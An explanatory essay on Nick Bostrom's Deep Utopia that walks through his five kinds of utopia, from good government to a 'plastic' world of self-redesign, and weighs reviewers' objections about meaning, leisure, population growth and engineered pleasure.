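# Nick Bostrom's five kinds of utopia in Deep Utopia

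## The book and its first three utopias: good government, plenty, and the end of work

*Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*, by the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom, was published by Ideapress in March 2024. Bostrom was the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed a few weeks after the book came out. His earlier *Superintelligence* (2014) examined how artificial intelligence far beyond the human level might end in disaster. In *Deep Utopia*, his online summary of the newer book, Bostrom (2024) instead supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth and technical power it brings. Human labour then becomes obsolete, and he asks what people would do all day and what the point of their lives would be.

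The book takes the form of a week of fictional lectures. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes an older Bostrom who lectures while students interrupt, the power fails and a dean cuts a session short. Three friends gatecrash the lectures and discuss them afterwards at the public baths. Reviewers disagreed about whether this format helps. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom said that the book does not argue for a thesis and "isn't trying to sell utopia". To get to the question "What then?", he also set aside the practical obstacles of getting AI systems to do what people want, stopping people from misusing them, and treating any digital minds decently.

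Much of what people do in a day has instrumental value, meaning it is worth doing for what it brings about. People brush their teeth to prevent decay and go to work to pay the rent. Something has intrinsic value if it is worth having or doing for its own sake, as many would say of friendship or listening to music. Many activities have both kinds of value. A runner may run for her heart and also because she likes running, and if a pill kept her heart healthy, she would lose the first reason but keep the second. Bostrom removes the instrumental reasons in stages to see which reasons are left.

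Technological maturity is at the far end, and *New Book Summary*, a digest from the site ToSummarise, defines it as control over nature close to the maximum possible. Bostrom calls a world "solved" when people and their machines have dealt with its practical problems. A solved world need not give everybody everything they want, because some people probably have unlimited appetites, he told Clearer Thinking.

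### The five kinds in order

Smith's review *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on the blogs of The Times of Israel, covers all five kinds of utopia. Each kind makes more human effort unnecessary than the one before.

| Utopia | What has been solved | What people must still do | What keeping fit involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and cultural | Laws, institutions and customs are good | Work, and share out goods that are still scarce | Exercise, in whatever time work leaves |
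| Post-scarcity | Material goods are plentiful | Work to put the resources to use | Exercise, with good food and equipment within everyone's reach |
| Post-work | Machines do the economic work | Unpaid tasks, such as study, housework and raising children | Exercise, with the whole day free for it |
| Post-instrumental | Machines do the unpaid practical tasks as well | Almost nothing that serves a practical purpose | A pill, or microscopic robots that condition the body during sleep |
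| Plastic | People can reshape surroundings, bodies and minds almost at will | Decide what to be | Choosing a body, and perhaps a mind that enjoys running |

In the last column, only the post-instrumental entry comes from Bostrom, as reported by Smith and Hammerton. The other four illustrate the steps using a single activity.

Not all writers on the book use the labels the same way. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* calls a world in which AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost "post-scarcity". On Smith's account, that world is already the post-work utopia. The distinction matters because a society can have plenty while its members still work to produce it.

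### Governance and cultural utopia

In a governance and cultural utopia, people have good laws, institutions and customs, but human life is otherwise much the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes most older utopian writing in these terms. Goods are still scarce and people still fall ill and die, but the government distributes goods fairly and everyone has good free health care.

Smith's examples are feminist and Marxist utopias, which belong here because they locate the fault in how people rule and treat one another. Feminists object to laws and customs that put women under men, and propose to change them. Marxists object to a class of owners who live off other people's work, and propose common ownership. Neither remedy requires new technology. Religious commonwealths and libertarian minimal states belong here for the same reasons, though supporters of these four utopias would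 agree on very little else.

The Marxist case fits Bostrom's first category less neatly than the feminist one does. Smith mentions the British writer Aaron Bastani, whose "fully automated luxury communism" combines a change of ownership with automation that ends scarcity and shortens the working day. That programme belongs to three of Bostrom's categories at once. The first category is best read as covering whatever part of a political ideal people could carry out with the technology they already have.

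Almost every value that people now live by survives at this level. Courage, thrift and hard work still matter, because without them somebody would go hungry or untreated. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that, by and large, nobody would want to live in the utopias people have attempted. A single improvement, such as ending childhood leukaemia, is easy to picture, but he thinks that combining enough improvements produces a world that is no longer attractive.

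### Post-scarcity utopia

Medieval Europeans imagined a land of plenty called Cockaigne, where the walls were sausage and the sky rained cheese, according to Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*. Bostrom believes that nearly every culture has imagined such a land. He said on Clearer Thinking that enough food and as much rest as one liked would already have been a fantasy to a peasant who laboured from morning to dusk. Many people now have full refrigerators and do not think they live in paradise. According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Bostrom says in his opening chapter that a significant share of humanity, and almost all of his readers, already live in some version of a utopia of abundance.

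Cockaigne offers both plenty and freedom from work, which Bostrom treats as separate kinds of utopia. In a post-scarcity utopia, as Smith explains it, resources are abundant but people still have to work to put them to use. Such a society might have cheap energy and enormous harvests but too few nurses. Thrift and charity towards the hungry lose most of their point there, but skill and usefulness to others still matter.

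Even complete material plenty would leave some wants unmet, because growth cannot make positional goods plentiful. The value of these goods depends on having more than others. Bostrom's example is a pair of billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. If one owns a 200-metre yacht and the other builds one of 210 metres, the first has to add 20 metres to his to regain the lead. However rich the world becomes, one of them will be disappointed. The Economist links this to the economist Fred Hirsch, who argued in 1977 that as people get richer, positional goods make up a growing share of what they want, so they spend more time competing for these goods and pay more for them. The same article adds that land would also stay scarce, and suggests that on a single planet housing could absorb much of even fantastic wealth, as it does in rich countries now. A "post-scarcity" world would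 therefore have plenty of food, clothing and machinery, but the best addresses and places at Oxford would still be scarce.

A growing population is the more serious threat, because it could take away the plenty. Thomas Malthus, the English economist, argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it has used up any gain in the means of living. In utopia, the worry is that people who can all afford large families will have them, until the surplus is split among so many people that each share is back at an ordinary level. New territory only postpones this. Smith quotes an earlier essay in which Bostrom wrote that rapid space colonisation could not keep up with "a free-breeding population of uploads", meaning minds that run as software and can copy themselves.

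That remark rests on a comparison of two growth rates. Settlers who spread out in all directions at close to the speed of light reach a volume of space that grows with the cube of the time elapsed. A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year grows exponentially, so it eventually outgrows that volume. Between the thousandth and the ten-thousandth year, the reachable volume increases a thousandfold, while a population growing by 1% a year increases by a factor of about 10<sup>39</sup>.

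People in today's wealthy societies have had fewer children as they have grown richer, which counts against the simple version of the worry. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, grants this but suspects it is "a temporary lull in a longer cycle of reproductive competition". He argues that if most people, or most self-copying machines, have no wish to multiply, but one lineage does and passes the trait on, selection will lead its descendants to outnumber everyone else's. Those who never cared about reproduction will still have to compete with them for land and energy. He doesn't predict that the competition will be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation, but he expects a future without competition to be unstable.

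If he is right, plenty depends on everyone coordinating, because restraint by nearly everybody is not enough. Bostrom similarly argues, in Smith's summary, that because land is finite, population control has to extend across national borders, and that some of the steps may have to come before technological progress "pulls the knots so tight that no fingers can untie them". The blogger behind Bayesian Investor complains in *Book review* that Bostrom raises Malthus's argument but gives too little analysis for a reader to tell whether there is a good answer. The blogger does not think it is a strong argument against utopia, but says the book leaves unclear what people would have to sacrifice to avoid the Malthusian outcome. That sacrifice could be large, since permanently limiting births or copying for everyone would give some authority a great deal of power.

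### Post-work utopia

In a post-work utopia, machines do the economic work and nobody needs a job. The idea is older than modern AI. In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", John Maynard Keynes projected the productivity growth of his time a hundred years ahead. In Bostrom's retelling, Keynes concluded that people would be four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. According to The Economist, he predicted a 15-hour working week.

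Keynes's hundred years are nearly up, and Bostrom roughly estimates that people work "maybe 25% less or something". The Economist reports a larger fall in rich countries, from more than 60 hours a week to fewer than 40, but it counts from the late nineteenth century, decades before Keynes wrote. On either measure, people took only part of the productivity gain as free time. If an hour's work yields six times as much as it did, a person who works 25% fewer hours still earns four and a half times as much, and could have kept the old standard of living by working a sixth of the old hours.

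Bostrom explains the gap on Clearer Thinking by saying that "greed has triumphed over sloth". People spent most of the increase, partly on real improvements and to a large extent on positional goods, where one household's new car means the neighbours must spend more to keep up. "We just have chosen to buy more stuff," he told Cuthbertson. "Chosen" may be too strong. In a later interview with Levy, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, Bostrom spoke of people who give up half of their waking hours "just to make ends meet", and compared their condition to a partial form of slavery. The two remarks can be reconciled if competition is part of what makes ends hard to meet. Where many families bid for the same few houses, one that works 15 hours a week will probably lose out to one that works 40, although all of them might be better off if they cut their hours together.

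Bostrom expects people to stop working because nobody would pay them, whereas Keynes expected them to stop because they had enough. If AI does everything better and more cheaply, people may still want bigger yachts but be unable to earn the money for them. Bostrom foresees "something approximating full unemployment". Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak, chief economist of the consulting firm BCG, disagreed with this forecast in BCG Henderson Institute's *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom*. He thinks that technology's economic effects have long lagged behind expectations. Their dispute is about whether and when mass unemployment will arrive, not whether people could live well in it.

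A few jobs might stay human because people care who does them. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom lists "priest, prostitute, politicians", jobs for which customers or voters may insist on a human even when a machine has all the same abilities. In the book he also considers customers who want a worker that is conscious, or one with moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. Machines could meet these two preferences if they were conscious or had moral status, but a customer who wants a human as such would still have to hire one.

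Bostrom calls the loss of paid work to machines shallow redundancy. Deep redundancy is the loss of practical reasons for unpaid activities too, and according to Hammerton, Bostrom regards the problem of purpose created by shallow redundancy as "relatively superficial" by comparison. People without jobs can still raise children, get fit and learn languages, and it still matters that they do. They lose the pride of being the breadwinner and whatever structure the working day gave them. Bostrom proposes a leisure culture that teaches people to use free time well. In a passage Hammerton quotes, he says this culture would promote hobbies, the arts, sport, nature, food and conversation, among other things, as "playgrounds for our souls". The teaching would have to start in childhood. Bostrom told Cuthbertson that society should come to value "enjoyment and appreciation rather than usefulness and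 efficiency", which would mean overhauling the school curriculum.

Keynes was gloomier on this point. He thought nobody could look forward to the age of leisure without dread, because people have trained too long to strive, and he found the example of the idle rich depressing. Bostrom's case, which Hammerton finds persuasive, rests partly on precedent. The Economist offers aristocrats, bohemians, monks, athletes and the retired as groups whose lives hint at how future people might spend their time. *Book review* reports that Bostrom also cites retirement and childhood, now that children no longer have to work, though people seldom think of either as unemployment.

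These precedents are encouraging but imperfect. Most children are preparing for a useful adulthood, and most retired people can look back on one. The aristocrats lived on other people's labour. Smith draws this objection from Marx, who held that the free time of a few rested on the surplus work of the many. Machines would remove that objection. Smith cites Aldous Huxley, who held that every right people enjoy is a burden on somebody else, and that they can enjoy it "with a good conscience" only when a machine bears the burden. But no whole society, including its working-age adults, has yet lived without any prospect of being needed at work. Bostrom's fallback argument is that leisure need not go well to be an improvement. In a passage Smith quotes, he writes that even a life of brawling, overeating and sleeping late could be far better than one of deprivation or "incessant grind".

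### Whether the order is a true sequence

Smith presents the five utopias as phases that follow one another. The notes to the BCG Henderson Institute episode use both "stages of utopia" and "taxonomy". The five utopias work well as a taxonomy that sorts societies by how much effort they leave to people, but the first three don't fit well into the fixed order that stages require.

Work could end under bad government, because the machines that make human labour worthless could belong to a small group as easily as to everyone. *Book review* says that income from capital and land could provide luxury for all "if things go well". Without a share in that income, a person who cannot sell their labour is destitute. The end of work might even make bad government easier. Smith cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that twentieth-century elites needed the masses as workers, soldiers and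 farmers, and that their successors may not. Levy suggested to Bostrom that abundance from AI would not reach everyone, since the United States is already very rich and denies services to its poor. Bostrom answered, "You might be right." He explained that the book starts from the postulate that everything goes extremely well, and that with reasonably good governance "everybody gets a share". A society can therefore be post-work without being a utopia, since utopia at every level also includes good government.

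Plenty can also arrive before good government, as it has in imperfectly governed countries where people have full refrigerators. It is more doubtful that plenty can last without good government. Avoiding the Malthusian problem requires coordination for as long as anyone is able to multiply, and positional competition can use up what growth provides. Bostrom makes policy a condition of plenty from the start. Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom’s predictions on life in an AI utopia* quotes him as writing that "the right economic policies would inaugurate an age of abundance".

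Wealth may also make fair government easier to achieve. Bostrom told Big Think that people find it easier to be generous after a windfall than when they must decide who will starve. In support, the article cites Muzafer Sherif's 1954 experiment, in which two groups of boys at a summer camp lived in peace until the researchers made them compete for limited resources. A few days at a camp are weak evidence about whole societies, and plenty would not end competition for status. Still, the effect is plausible, and if it is real, the first two utopias would support each other and neither would have to come first. Bostrom describes governance as a continuous effort by many people, with no clever answer that settles it, which suggests that the effort would have to continue as a society moved from one kind of utopia to the next.

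The order is much firmer between the third utopia and the fourth. Machines that could take over every practical task at home could also take over nearly every paid one, so a post-instrumental society would also be a post-work society, apart from the few jobs that customers reserve for humans. But a post-work society need not be post-instrumental. Smith observes that Bill Gates has no need to work but, for now, still has to brush his teeth.

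## Post-instrumental utopia: when no human effort is needed

Bostrom uses the term "post-instrumental utopia" for a condition in which "human efforts are not needed for any practical purpose", paid or unpaid. Gates would not have to brush his teeth either. Few people would miss such chores, but this redundancy is deep because machines would also take over much of what people had planned to do with their free time once their jobs were gone.

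### Shopping, exercise, learning and parenting

People shop to get things that suit them, but an AI might know a customer's taste better than she does and have a coat delivered before she thinks of wanting one. If she shopped for herself, she would come home with a worse coat. She may still enjoy browsing and the company of whoever goes with her, but she would have no other reason to go. Chace, who reviewed the book on his own website, adds gardening and collecting antiques to the pastimes that AI would make feel pointless. A collector's pleasure in a find probably depends on believing that nobody else would have spotted it, so AI would take away some of the fun as well as the usefulness.

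With Bostrom's microscopic robots to keep them strong and healthy, people would exercise only if they enjoyed it.

Learning would remain necessary for longer, because gaining knowledge and skills without study would require an AI that could edit people's brains. According to Hammerton, Bostrom spends a five-page handout on the prospects for this, and he explained the difficulty to Bi. A machine would first have to read the current state of millions, billions or even trillions of synapses, the connections between brain cells. It would then have to work out what they encode and which ones to change to add, say, a new language without damaging existing knowledge or altering the personality too much. Finally, it would have to make those changes physically. Bostrom considers this a task for mature superintelligence, and until then the best way to learn is still to read, think and talk. Afterwards,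 people would study only out of curiosity and for the pleasure of finding things out. Since a person can discover an answer only once, Bostrom suggests that ignorance "might become a scarce commodity", which long-lived people would save, like a rare champagne, for special occasions.

Today, parents keep their children safe, teach them and comfort them. Bostrom, quoted by Cuthbertson, writes that a superintelligent AI could build "a perfect parent substitute", and that you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Chace adds that even if parents still raised their children themselves, this would fill only a small part of a very long life.

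The remaining reason is the relationship itself. Bostrom told Bi that there is some value in continuing an existing bond between two particular people. Replacing a parent with a robot would destroy that value, even if the robot looked identical and nobody noticed. This is a stronger reason for a mother to keep raising a six-year-old who already loves her than for a couple to raise a child they have not yet had, since they have no relationship with that child to continue. The argument also doesn't settle how much worse than a robot's care a parent's can be before the bond no longer justifies it.

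Arena Magazine's reviewer observes that many activities people think they value for their own sake are largely instrumental, and lose their appeal when nobody benefits from them. Bostrom compares practical necessities, such as earning the rent and looking after one's teeth, to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. On Clearer Thinking, he asked whether people without such necessities would become "contented pleasure blobs" or whether something else would give their lives structure.

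### Bostrom's answers, in order

Bostrom first notes that ending the suffering of people and animals might be reason enough to want a world that needs no human effort. He then sets this aside to ask what else would be good about it, starting from an empty slate and adding one kind of value at a time. Cuthbertson reports that the book calls Bostrom's answers "five rings of defence".

Bostrom begins with pleasure, in far greater amounts than people can now experience. He admits that it is intellectually uninteresting, but he thinks people dismiss it too quickly and that it "might ultimately be the most important single thing". Next he adds experience texture, his term for richer mental content that comes with the pleasure, such as contemplating beauty, understanding a truth or admiring goodness. In some traditional ideas of heaven, for example, the blessed feel love and happiness from contemplating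 God's perfect goodness. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports that Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived long enough would run out of new art to appreciate.

The utopians described so far only contemplate and feel, so Bostrom adds activities that people value for their own sake. Simple pleasures may lose little with repetition. In a passage Alexander quotes, Bostrom says that the supply of profound truths may be limited but "you can always put another kettle on", and that the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier.

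Many activities, however, need an aim. When the world no longer provides one, people can adopt a goal to have something to strive for, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. His example is golf, which shows why the goal has to include the means of reaching it.

Suppose a golfer's only goal is for her ball to go into each of the 18 holes. A robot could carry it round, so she has no reason to leave the clubhouse. If she adds that she has to do it herself, the easiest method is to walk round and drop the ball in by hand, which gives her a reason to walk but none to play golf. She has to swing a club only if her goal is to get the ball into the holes herself by hitting it with one. Carrying the ball would then not achieve her goal. With better technology, she would have to exclude more, such as a ball that steers itself. Once she has done so, no machine can achieve the goal for her, and her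 effort is useful again, though only within the game.

People already accept such limits. Alexander points out that a helicopter can take a climber to the top of Everest, but everyone knows this would be cheating. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom told Raskin that as children he and his friends invented a new game almost every day, and that "we might all be like children again". AI could help invent the games, but people would have to play them themselves.

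Nobody needs the golf ball to be in the hole, though, and Bostrom accepts that some people will want a purpose they did not invent. His last answer is that other people can supply one. Suppose Ann wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Ann to do a certain thing herself. She cannot satisfy him by sending a machine. Bostrom calls this bare version "a bit hokey" but thinks subtler ones are common. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gave the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write a very good one, but whoever asked for the speech wanted a friend to put thought into it. Traditions can work this way too, because if robots perform the rituals, nobody has kept up the tradition. Alexander's clearest cases are religious, since people cannot build robots to fast for them on Yom Kippur. He suggests that an atheist might instead honour a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants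 to remember her.

These purposes last only as long as people want things from one another, and Bostrom recognizes that this could change. AI companions may become better friends than humans are. Most people now dislike the idea, but he wonders whether a generation that grew up with such companions would regard the preference for humans as a hang-up. If it did, the couple at the wedding might care only about how good the speech is.

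Bostrom also expects people to notice reasons that they now overlook. He compares these "quiet" values to the stars, which are there all day but can't be seen until the sun sets. While there is injustice to fight and pain to prevent, people rightly attend to those first. If those problems were solved, it would make sense to care more about honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. Such reasons can exist before people have time to act on them, even if a sceptic might object that people with nothing important to do will always find small things important. For example, someone who is too busy to visit a grave until Sunday also had a reason to go earlier in the week.

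### Whether a redundant life can have meaning

A life can be pleasant and busy and still lack meaning. Philosophers generally treat meaning and happiness as separate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), and most would say life inside a machine that produced pleasant experiences might be happy but would not be meaningful.

Bostrom tests his utopia against the theory of Thaddeus Metz, a prominent writer on meaning in life. As an objectivist, Metz does not think a life becomes meaningful merely because the person living it finds it so. In Hammerton's account, Metz holds that for their lives to be meaningful, people must orient themselves towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Bostrom grants that people cannot meet this condition if machines do everything better.

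He might have contested it. A surgeon who saves a patient has done something valuable even if a colleague next door could have done it equally well. But in Bostrom's world, the machine would operate better than she does, so she would put the patient at risk by insisting on operating herself, much as parents would harm a child by raising the child themselves.

Bostrom questions whether people need to make a difference to events. He argues that people who make none can still be virtuous, and can love and appreciate the good around them. Utopia would give them better opportunities for this than the present world does, and he asks why that isn't enough. He takes the idea further in his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Chace, who seems to credit the theory to Metz, explains that a purpose is encompassing if it absorbs a lot of a person's time and energy, and transcendental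 if it serves something beyond their mundane life. Hammerton says that on this theory people can live meaningfully without producing anything good, for instance by loving and appreciating what is already good.

Golf can absorb a person's time and energy, but it would probably fail the second half of that test because it is hard to see what it serves beyond itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists skill at long-distance spitting among the things that objectivists think no amount of devotion could make meaningful. But it also counts becoming an excellent dancer as a way to add meaning, so a game might qualify if the skill were fine enough. A life devoted to God or to a tradition would pass more easily. If Bostrom's theory is right, meaning in utopia depends heavily on the last of his answers.

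Most objectivists think people must exercise some kind of agency for their lives to have meaning. Some recent writers disagree, arguing that being loved, or even resting, can also give a life meaning. Bostrom may not need their support, because loving and appreciating are already things people do. Redundant people lose their effect on the world, which is most damaging if, as some philosophers hold, a life's meaning depends on its good consequences.

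Hammerton objects that Bostrom offers one plausible theory on which utopian lives have meaning but does not systematically defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also claims that intense beauty and pleasure might make up for any lack of meaning. Hammerton says readers would need an account of how to weigh these values against one another to judge that claim, and Bostrom does not give one.

### Alexander's objections

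Alexander doubts sport would survive if people understood it completely. Success in weightlifting depends on biology and training, and the sport is exciting because nobody fully understands either. If scientists did, a computer could predict exactly how much anyone could lift after one or two years. The few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect training programme most exactly, and one of them might lose the gold medal by missing a session to attend their mother's funeral. Team games would stay a little more uncertain, because nobody could predict every gust of wind. But if athletes could also redesign their bodies, he expects almost all sporting talent would come from arguing over what counts as an unfair advantage.

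This is a more serious problem for contests than for sport in general. People still play chess even though computers have been better at it than any human for decades, but they might stop playing a game if they knew the result in advance. A hill walker, by contrast, usually knows before she sets out that she can reach the top, and she enjoys the walk anyway. Competitors could also agree not to use forecasts, just as golfers agree not to carry the ball.

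Religion faces a similar difficulty if vastly more intelligent people can work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, they lose the purposes that depended on belief. If one is, Alexander thinks going to church might be like doing taxes, a regular duty to a higher power that punishes those who neglect it. He also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs, or atone if they could remove their sinfulness with neurotechnology.

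The comparison with taxes assumes that worship needs faith and mystery. In the heaven Bostrom describes, the blessed contemplate God and love him as a result, and believers do not usually consider this a chore. Alexander's question about needs is harder to answer, because people now spend much of their religious lives asking for help and forgiveness.

He also finds some of Bostrom's purposes "a little gimmicky". For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber then makes a difference by preventing the sadness, and the person who pledged makes a difference by giving the climber a purpose. Alexander thinks it would be more natural to compete in something that one's community cares about, such as the World Cup. The difference seems to be that the person who pledged wants the climb only to give the climber something to do, whereas football fans want their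 team to win, and the grandmother wanted her family to remember her, whether or not anyone needed a purpose.

Alexander sees no way for people in utopia to find purpose in a unique contribution that directly affects many living people. He consoles himself that most people do not make one now. This understates the loss, because most people now help at least a few others, such as pupils, patients or their own children, who would be worse off without them.

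### Zones where utopia is suspended

Alexander likes only one part of the book without reservation, its brief remarks about zones without utopia. A climber who wants real danger could climb Everest in a zone without rescue machines, where a fall would kill her. Bostrom does not develop the idea, so Alexander applies it to his own objections. People who regretted learning the truth about God could have the knowledge erased and live in a zone where they were not clever enough to work it out again. Weightlifters could live where nobody understands genetics and everyone has a randomly selected biological body. Others could farm as the Amish do, and go hungry if the corn failed.

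Unlike golf, these zones would restore real needs. A person's decision to enter might be as arbitrary as taking up golf, but once inside, a farmer would have to grow corn in order to eat, which would bring back Bostrom's exoskeleton of necessity. People outside would have to let those inside suffer. Alexander asks what should happen if a climber lying in a crevasse shouts that she regrets her choice. If rescuers come, the danger was never quite real, but otherwise they leave someone to die whom they could save with no effort. He suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, and wonders whether the law should allow zones without one. Children born in a farming zone would be a harder case, since they would go hungry for a purpose their parents had chosen. Alexander observes that open questions like these would keep politics going, and that politics might itself be a source of meaning.

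### Whether new meanings would replace the old

Zones without utopia would preserve the purposes people have now. Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, argues that people could do without many of them. Chapman is not responding to Bostrom, but asks what people would find meaningful if superintelligence turned out surprisingly well. A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster. Particular meanings fade all the time. Events that once seemed momentous in a person's life stop mattering, and people have mostly forgotten the public controversies of a few years ago. New meanings always replace them, so Chapman does not expect much meaning to disappear and thinks there might be far more of it. Chapman thinks work is meaningful only for a minority. Many others enjoy the company but not the tasks, and they could have that company without the work in an improved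 version of village life.

The replacements Chapman has in mind all happened among people who still had to earn a living and look after one another. New meanings may have appeared so easily because people always had new needs to meet. People can clearly adapt when particular meanings fade, but nobody has yet had to adapt to losing all practical meanings at once.

Chapman would also reject the kind of meaning that Bostrom's theory describes. Chapman argues that people who look for a transcendent purpose undervalue the meanings already available to them, and that the search is self-defeating. Bostrom briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and the blogger behind Bayesian Investor thinks this is a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones. The blogger also expects that their own feelings about having a purpose would change greatly over a life of millions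 of years. However, giving up the attachment can take years of practice, and the practice gives people a purpose in the meantime.

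## Plastic utopia: when people can redesign themselves

In a plastic utopia, machines have taken over everything that people used to put effort into, and people can also change their own bodies, experiences and psychology. On The Jeff Bullas Show's *Philosophy and AI* in 2024, Bostrom placed this utopia "one step beyond" the post-instrumental one. People could give up an attachment to purpose without years of practice. A person who felt useless could delete the feeling, or the wish to be useful that caused it.

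People in a post-instrumental utopia can still climb a mountain because they enjoy it, but the power to redesign themselves removes this reason. Bostrom imagines a climber who puts up with sore feet for the satisfaction of looking out to the horizon from the top. In a plastic utopia, if she only wants that joy, she could get it at home from a drug or direct brain stimulation, without side effects or addiction. Enjoyment then gives her no reason to climb rather than stay in bed, because she can enjoy either as much as she likes.

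Bostrom uses the term "autopotency" for the power to change one's own mental and bodily states directly. Arena Magazine lists emotions, mental abilities and desires among the things people could alter with a thought or a pill. Altering desires is the most radical of these because it changes what a person wants, and she has to judge the result either by the values she had before or by the ones she has afterwards. Installing a knowledge of mathematics in her brain, by contrast, gives her something she already wanted, only faster.

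### How a plastic world differs from a solved one

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that a "solved world" and a "plastic world" are "two different concepts", but did not spell out the difference there. His other descriptions suggest that a solved world has no pressing practical problems left, whereas in a plastic world people can reshape almost anything, including themselves. In principle, either could exist without the other. A society might end disease and war and automate all its work without finding a safe way to change anyone's mood. A plastic civilisation might still be at war, with soldiers who had edited out their fear. Bostrom does not always keep the terms apart. In his summary of the book, he describes human nature as "fully malleable" and calls the result a solved world.

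In an interview with The Creative Process, Bostrom contrasted a world much like the present one, except that nobody has to work, with one where human nature becomes "plastic in the sense of malleable". People in the first world have to decide what to do, while those in the second also have to decide what kind of being to be, and which flaws to keep because those flaws make them who they are. Almost anyone would repair a bad knee or poor eyesight. After enough repairs, Bostrom says, the result is "some sort of idealized ethereal being" that may no longer be human. He thinks this might be a desirable destiny but would not rush to it. In a line from Deep Utopia that Cuthbertson quotes, he recommends asking about "the optimal trajectory" instead of the optimal state. One reason to go slowly is that each change also alters the person who will decide on the next, so someone who began by removing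 her attachment to her flaws would see little reason to stop.

Some people might refuse to change themselves. Bostrom told The Jeff Bullas Show that a golfer whose values forbid self-modification cannot take a shortcut to enjoyment. She would still have to swing a club at a ball to get her "little dribbles of pleasure", so she would still have a practical reason to play. She could also remove the value that forbids self-modification, but as long as she holds it she has a reason not to, much as a vegetarian has a reason to refuse a pill that would make him indifferent to animals.

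### Boredom and boringness

Boredom is a feeling, so autopotent people could abolish it. They could also install new goals in their minds if they struggled to care about the ones they set themselves. Boringness is a property of a person's life rather than their mood, and Bostrom argues that changing the mood cannot remove it.

Bostrom's example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City* whose mind runs as software. Peer has rewired himself to feel intense joy in carving perfect chair legs, and he still feels it after carving hundreds of thousands of them. He is not bored, but his life seems profoundly boring and meaningless.

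Subjectivists hold that a life is meaningful if the person living it finds it so, or gets what they most want. Because Peer has given himself a passion for what he does, they have to count his life as very meaningful, and some would accept this. The American philosopher Richard Taylor similarly argued in 1970 that Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever, would have a meaningful life if the gods had also given him a passion for rolling stones.

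Objectivists ask whether the carving is worth doing. On Metz's theory, a meaningful life improves over time and includes originality and help to others. Peer's latest leg is no better than the thousands before it, it isn't original, and in a solved world nobody needs it. The philosopher Susan Wolf combines the two views, holding that a person must love something that is worth loving. People in a plastic utopia can always use their autopotency to make themselves love something, but on Wolf's view their lives could be meaningful only if they still had something worth loving.

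The trouble with Peer's life seems to be that his delight is out of proportion to what he delights in. It isn't obvious that the rewiring itself makes his life boring. If a woodturner had loved chair legs this much from birth and had made as many, most people would find his life just as dull. And if a father found his small children tedious and changed himself so that he delighted in them, few people would call his life empty, even though he too had engineered his feelings.

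Peer does not find his life boring, so a subjectivist can still ask who does. The answer must be that a discerning observer would, but Bostrom gives a reason to distrust that answer. He told The Jeff Bullas Show that people must separate the question of which utopia is "most interesting to look at" from the question of which is best to live in. If only observers find Peer's life boring, he has no reason to mind. To count this against Peer's life, Bostrom needs the further claim that an interesting life is better for the person living it, even if that person cannot feel the difference.

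### Engineered pleasure and the charge of cheating

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, treats engineered bliss, or "wireheading", as the worst case, in which anyone who could find nothing else to do would be perfectly happy forever. Cuthbertson quotes a starker line from the book, that we will "either be bored out of our minds" or turn into pleasure blobs. In interviews Bostrom only asks whether this would happen, though the line reads like a prediction. He told The Jeff Bullas Show that he deliberately made some early parts of the book unappealing.

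Part of his defence of engineered pleasure is that people judge it by poor examples. The closest thing they know is drugs, which bring squalor and unpleasant after-effects that mature technology could avoid. Alexander imagines walking through the woods at sunrise while feeling the joy of a first child's birth, Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity and the ecstasy of St Teresa, then a different blend in the afternoon. Bostrom is optimistic that people could combine very high levels of enjoyment with creative work and the company of others.

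He also told Clearer Thinking that people who look down on this kind of pleasure might change their minds if they tried it. But that would be weak evidence that the pleasure was good for them, because a drug could make people approve of taking it whether or not it was good for them.

People could also engineer the feeling of meaning. Alexander points out that people often call a mystical vision or a trip on the drug MDMA the most meaningful experience of their lives. A plastic civilisation could produce such experiences on demand, so nobody would have to feel that life was empty. He says the remaining worry is that the feelings would be "objectively wrong and contemptible", because the people who had them would have cheated.

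The classic form of this worry is the experience machine, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person floats in a tank while electrodes give her any experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and she believes they are real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do certain things, not only experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, they want contact with a reality that people did not make.

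Nozick then imagined two more machines, and a plastic utopia would contain both. A transformation machine turns its user into whatever kind of person she wants to be, which is close to autopotency. A result machine brings about any effect its user would have had on the world, as the machines in a post-instrumental utopia do. Nozick suspected that people would still feel something was missing, because the machines would be living their lives for them.

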